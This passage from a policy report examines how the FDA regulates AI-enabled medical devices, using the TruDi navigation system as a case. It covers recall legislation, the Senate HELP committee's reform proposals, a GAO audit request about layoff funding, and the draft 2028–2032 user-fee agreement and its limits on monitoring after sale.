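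But the FDA has to know that a device deserves such a study, and the public summaries of TruDi's clearances do not mention AI. In a case like TruDi's, it might be more useful if the FDA could require manufacturers to report when they add AI to a surgical device and to keep a record of what the software showed the surgeon. TruDi could not archive patient data until version 3.

Device makers oppose new monitoring rules. AdvaMed told the FDA that "duplicative or prescriptive" requirements could harm both patient safety and innovation, MedTech Dive reported. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association (MDMA) argued that "locked" AI models, which do not change on their own after release, may carry less risk and need no monitoring after sale. A locked model is more predictable than one that keeps learning, but the bleeding detector described earlier was locked and still became less accurate because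 the hospital changed its scanners.

### The Medical Device Recall Improvement Act

The U.S. Senate's *Medical Device Recall Improvement Act of 2025* (2025), introduced on 10 December 2025, would create an electronic format for recall notices. It went to the Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP) Committee the same day, and the committee had taken no further recorded action by June 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

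Before the bill, Senators Dick Durbin and Richard Blumenthal had asked the GAO to examine how the FDA oversees medical device recalls, following up on a similar inquiry in 2011, according to ProPublica's *GAO Will Open Investigation Into FDA Oversight of Medical Device Recalls*.

The bill might have helped with the TruDi recall of September 2023, when the company wrote to customers about a software version that showed the tip of a curette in the wrong place. A hospital could match an electronic notice against its equipment records automatically, faster than staff could route a letter from the mailroom to the operating room. For TruDi, the notice would have needed to include the software version, because only one version had the fault.

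It would have done nothing about the AI features, because a better recall notice helps only after a company or the FDA has found a fault and started a recall. No public recall of TruDi concerns its AI.

### The Senate committee's case against unpredictable reviews

On 17 February 2026, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Republican and a doctor who chairs the Senate HELP Committee, released the committee's *Patients and Families First*, a plan for reforming the FDA that covers drugs, devices and food. It lists ideas for later legislation and changes no law. Cassidy's main complaint was that "unnecessary bottlenecks" keep products from patients, according to the College of American Pathologists' *FDA modernization proposals target AI, digital tools*.

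The committee wrote that companies face a "reviewer lottery", in which important questions depend on the views of a few people at the FDA. Suppose one reviewer would accept the liver software described earlier based on 300 test scans from two hospitals, while another would want 600 scans from five. The company cannot know which reviewer it will get, so it cannot budget for the study. If it disagrees with the reviewer, it can give in or begin a slow and expensive appeal. The committee argued that this uncertainty discourages investment and delays treatments, and that small and medium-sized companies struggle with it most.

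This is a real burden, and patients bear some of it if a good product arrives late or never. But the committee relied mainly on what companies and other interested groups had told it, and a company that has to do more tests will often call the reviewer unreasonable. The FDA has since reported that it put every recent 510(k) in one category of radiology AI on hold, at least partly over the performance tests or their results. So some companies that seem to have been assigned a difficult reviewer may have submitted weak evidence.

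The committee also noted that FDA teams differ in how familiar they are with AI. It wanted broadly applicable guidance, better tools and expertise for reviewers, and more outside fellowships and partnerships to bring in specialists. Its chapters on AI and devices do not mention the 2025 layoffs, which probably made reviews less consistent by giving some companies a new reviewer midway through a review.

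### What the committee proposed for AI and other software

The FDA reviews a device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same, but software changes constantly. The committee feared that a growing number of updates could overwhelm the agency. It wanted the FDA to make full use of predetermined change control plans and asked Congress to consider changing or adding to the review pathways for software.

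One model it discussed was a pilot that the FDA ran from 2017 to 2022. The FDA examined how a company developed, tested and updated its software and, if satisfied, gave the company more freedom to launch products without a full review of each. The results were mixed. The FDA said its lack of legal authority had discouraged companies from joining, because they could not tell whether the program would last.

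Congress could give the FDA that authority, but precertification has the same weakness as the petition on radiology AI that the FDA refused in April. A company with good procedures can still test a particular product badly. Acclarent probably launched TruDi's AI features without a product review. Precertification might also have let it do so, but the FDA would have inspected the company's methods first.

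The committee called the FDA's action plan outdated because it dealt almost entirely with machine learning and left out generative AI. The FDA has since begun to address generative AI in its August 2026 discussion paper. The committee also wanted to make it easier to move AI devices into a higher or lower risk class as evidence from their use accumulates. It asked manufacturers to explain how they develop their algorithms without giving doctors and patients too much detail, and warned against overlapping rules from different agencies.

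The committee's sharpest criticism concerned clinical decision support, software that advises health professionals. The committee thought the FDA's 2022 guidance claimed authority over many tools that Congress had excluded in 2016. Hospitals write many of these tools for their own staff and had never had to deal with the FDA or pay its fees. The committee acknowledged that the agency had revised the guidance in January but urged it to stay within the limits Congress had set.

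The committee is right that Congress excluded many of these tools from the definition of a device, but the exclusion does not cover AI whose reasoning a professional cannot check. The dispute has little bearing on TruDi, because software that analyzes medical images is still a device.

The committee mentioned that AI could improve surveillance after sale, but in its chapters on AI and devices it did not propose requiring companies or hospitals to check whether AI devices remain accurate. This is the largest omission, because faster and more predictable reviews leave more faults to be found after sale.

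### Pallone's request for an audit

Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee focused on the lost staff. On 14 July 2026, Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, asked the GAO to examine how the FDA had paid for the 2025 layoffs. He attributed the layoffs to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. The law allows the FDA to spend user fees only on specified activities related to product review.

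At a meeting with drug companies in February 2026, the FDA acknowledged that it had used their fees to pay for severance and unused leave. Its payroll spending from drug fees rose about 6%, from $918 million in fiscal 2024 to $972 million in fiscal 2025, even though the agency was shrinking. House Energy and Commerce Democrats published these figures in a letter, which has no equivalent figures for device fees. It is therefore unclear whether device fees also paid for severance and unused leave.

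Pallone's staff stated in the press release *Pallone Requests GAO Review FDA's Use of User Fee Funds on DOGE Layoffs* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, 2026) that the activities user fees may fund do not include the costs of the layoffs. In his letter to the GAO, Pallone likewise argues that neither the law nor the FDA's agreements with industry allow such spending, and he asks whether it was lawful. One argument for the FDA is that severance is a normal cost of employing staff, and the agency paid it to people who had done work that the fees cover.

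Other questions in the letter matter more for AI devices. Pallone asked which centers and offices the departing staff came from and what they did. A detailed answer could confirm or correct the figure of about 15 lost AI scientists, which comes from unnamed insiders. He also asked how many remaining employees could not work on certain reviews, for example because they were discussing jobs with outside companies. Staff totals include these employees even though they add little to the FDA's capacity.

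The letter does not mention AI. An audit cannot reinstate the staff who were laid off, and it would not have changed the TruDi cases, since both operations took place before the layoffs. Pallone's staff had already asked the FDA their questions and received no answer. GAO studies often take a year or more, so this one may not be ready before Congress has to decide on the next round of fees.

### How user fees tie staffing to deadlines

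Device makers pay the FDA an annual registration fee and a fee for most applications. In return, the FDA promises to decide on applications by set deadlines, and it uses the money to employ staff for this work. The law establishes the fees, while a "commitment letter" negotiated by the FDA and the industry contains the deadlines and other promises.

The FDA received 4,151 submissions through its 510(k) pathway in fiscal 2025, according to its *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)*. At the average of 104 staff hours each, reviewing them would take about 207 people working for a year. With a fifth fewer people and the same number of submissions, the FDA could cut the time per review to about 83 hours, miss its deadlines, or borrow staff from other work. It probably borrowed staff in 2025, since the hours per review barely fell and it met nearly all its deadlines.

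The fees therefore protect the work that companies pay for. If the FDA misses a deadline for that work, the delay appears in a public report and annoys the companies, but nobody notices when its staff have no time to study AI drift.

Two conditions in the law are meant to stop fees from replacing public money. The FDA can collect fees only if Congress gives its device program a minimum amount, and the agency must spend a minimum amount of its public funding on device reviews. The FDA and the industry want to loosen both conditions so that a tight federal budget does less damage.

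The FDA's authority to collect device fees expires on 30 September 2027. If Congress let it lapse, the agency would have to spend its reserves and then cut staff, which neither party nor the industry wants. A renewal is therefore one of the few FDA bills Congress is likely to pass, and members can try to attach other changes to it. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told Roll Call that everyone knows there will be "a reckoning" at least once every five years.

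Congress does not have to use the fee renewal to change policy. When it last renewed the fees, in September 2022, it left out most of the policy changes that members had proposed. It passed the law on predetermined change control plans three months later, in a separate spending package.

### The draft agreement for 2028 to 2032

The FDA published a draft of the next commitment letter in July 2026. The deal would bring in about $580 million a year, 1.5% above the current baseline, according to Al-Faruque's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* (2026). Most American companies would pay slightly less and foreign ones more. These are the main promises relevant to AI devices in FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*.

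| Subject | Promise | Numerical target |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) decisions | 95% within 90 days of FDA review time | Yes |
| Average total 510(k) time, including the company's | 128 days for 2028 submissions, falling to 112 for 2032 | Yes, shared with companies |
| Hiring | "Sufficient numbers and types" of experts | No |
| AI expertise | More knowledge of generative AI, adaptive algorithms and change plans | No |
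| Reviewer training | More training on digital health across review divisions | No |
| Discussions with industry on topics such as generative AI | At least once a year | Yes |

The targets are firm for speed but vague for expertise. The target for total time will be hard to meet, since the average 510(k) clearance took about 156 days in the first half of 2026. The target and this average are calculated slightly differently, but if they are roughly comparable, the FDA and companies would have to cut the time by more than a quarter by 2032. Barbara Marsden, an FDA policy official, said at a public meeting in August that the agency had gone about as far as it realistically could with its performance goals and would concentrate on consistency.

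The current agreement had numerical hiring goals for its first three years, but the draft has none. Dropping them is a smaller loss than it seems, because they counted people who merely moved within the FDA. Instead, CDRH would publish its staff numbers by office twice a year, and its hires and ratio of reviewers to managers once a year. From fiscal 2030, it would also report each office's review capacity.

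This would show a collapse in staffing much sooner than in 2025, when outsiders had to rely on leaks and a staff directory. But a loss of AI specialists could still go unnoticed, because DIDSR is a division within a larger office, and the office's total could stay level if it hired chemists or engineers instead.

The industry wanted protection against paying for reviewers the FDA never hired. Mark Leahey, head of MDMA, said companies had expected "more bodies to be in seats" by this stage of the current agreement. Under the draft, the FDA would have to lower registration fees the next year if its reserves exceeded 15 weeks of operating costs. Lower fees would return money to companies but would not help patients if the FDA could not recruit.

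Supporters of the deal also raised concerns about staffing and accountability for hiring, according to *Stakeholders Generally Back Draft MDUFA VI Letter Despite Concerns* from MichBio, Michigan's bioscience trade group. In October, CDRH's leaders said restaffing was a priority, and the headline of RAPS's *Tarver* described the center as on a "recruiting tear".

### Monitoring after sale

The draft does much less for monitoring. It limits the fee money set aside for "real-world evidence" (evidence from ordinary medical care) to uses before sale, such as supporting an application for a new device or a new use of an existing one. The FDA had previously drawn on user fees for its active surveillance system when Congress did not fund it. The restriction would probably prevent the agency from doing so again.

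It also affects the National Evaluation System for health Technology (NEST), which helps companies and the FDA use health records and other data from ordinary care. NEST could use device fees to find good data for applications, but would have to become financially independent by the end of the agreement. If it took the money, the two trade associations would appoint at least a quarter of its board. Some of the data NEST collects for applications could also help detect problems after devices are sold, but the fees could not pay for detecting them.

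In the draft, the FDA promises to encourage approaches to digital health that "balance premarket and postmarket evidence". This could help, and it resembles the trade the agency raised in its discussion paper on generative AI. But if the FDA accepts less evidence before sale, it will need money to check what companies report afterwards, and the draft does not set any aside.

At the public meeting in August, patient groups called for greater emphasis on safety after sale, MedTech Dive reported. At the first public meeting on the deal, Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, had asked for fees to fund studies of devices already in use, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI*. The law already sets a precedent by letting the FDA spend drug companies' fees on safety work after sale.

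The industry's position is understandable, since companies agreed to the fees to get faster and better reviews. But patients do not have a vote in the negotiations, and public money for device surveillance has fallen short. If Congress wants more monitoring, it will have to pay for that separately or change the fee agreement.

The draft would have made little difference for TruDi. More AI expertise at the FDA helps when a company submits its AI for review, but the draft does not change the rules on when a software update needs a new 510(k). It also does not require a maker to count how often surgeons use a feature or how often it goes wrong. Congress could add such requirements to the renewal bill, but no text of the bill is public yet.

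The FDA must send its final recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027, about eight and a half months before the fees expire. In November 2026, a senior FDA official said the midterm election results would probably not affect the renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.
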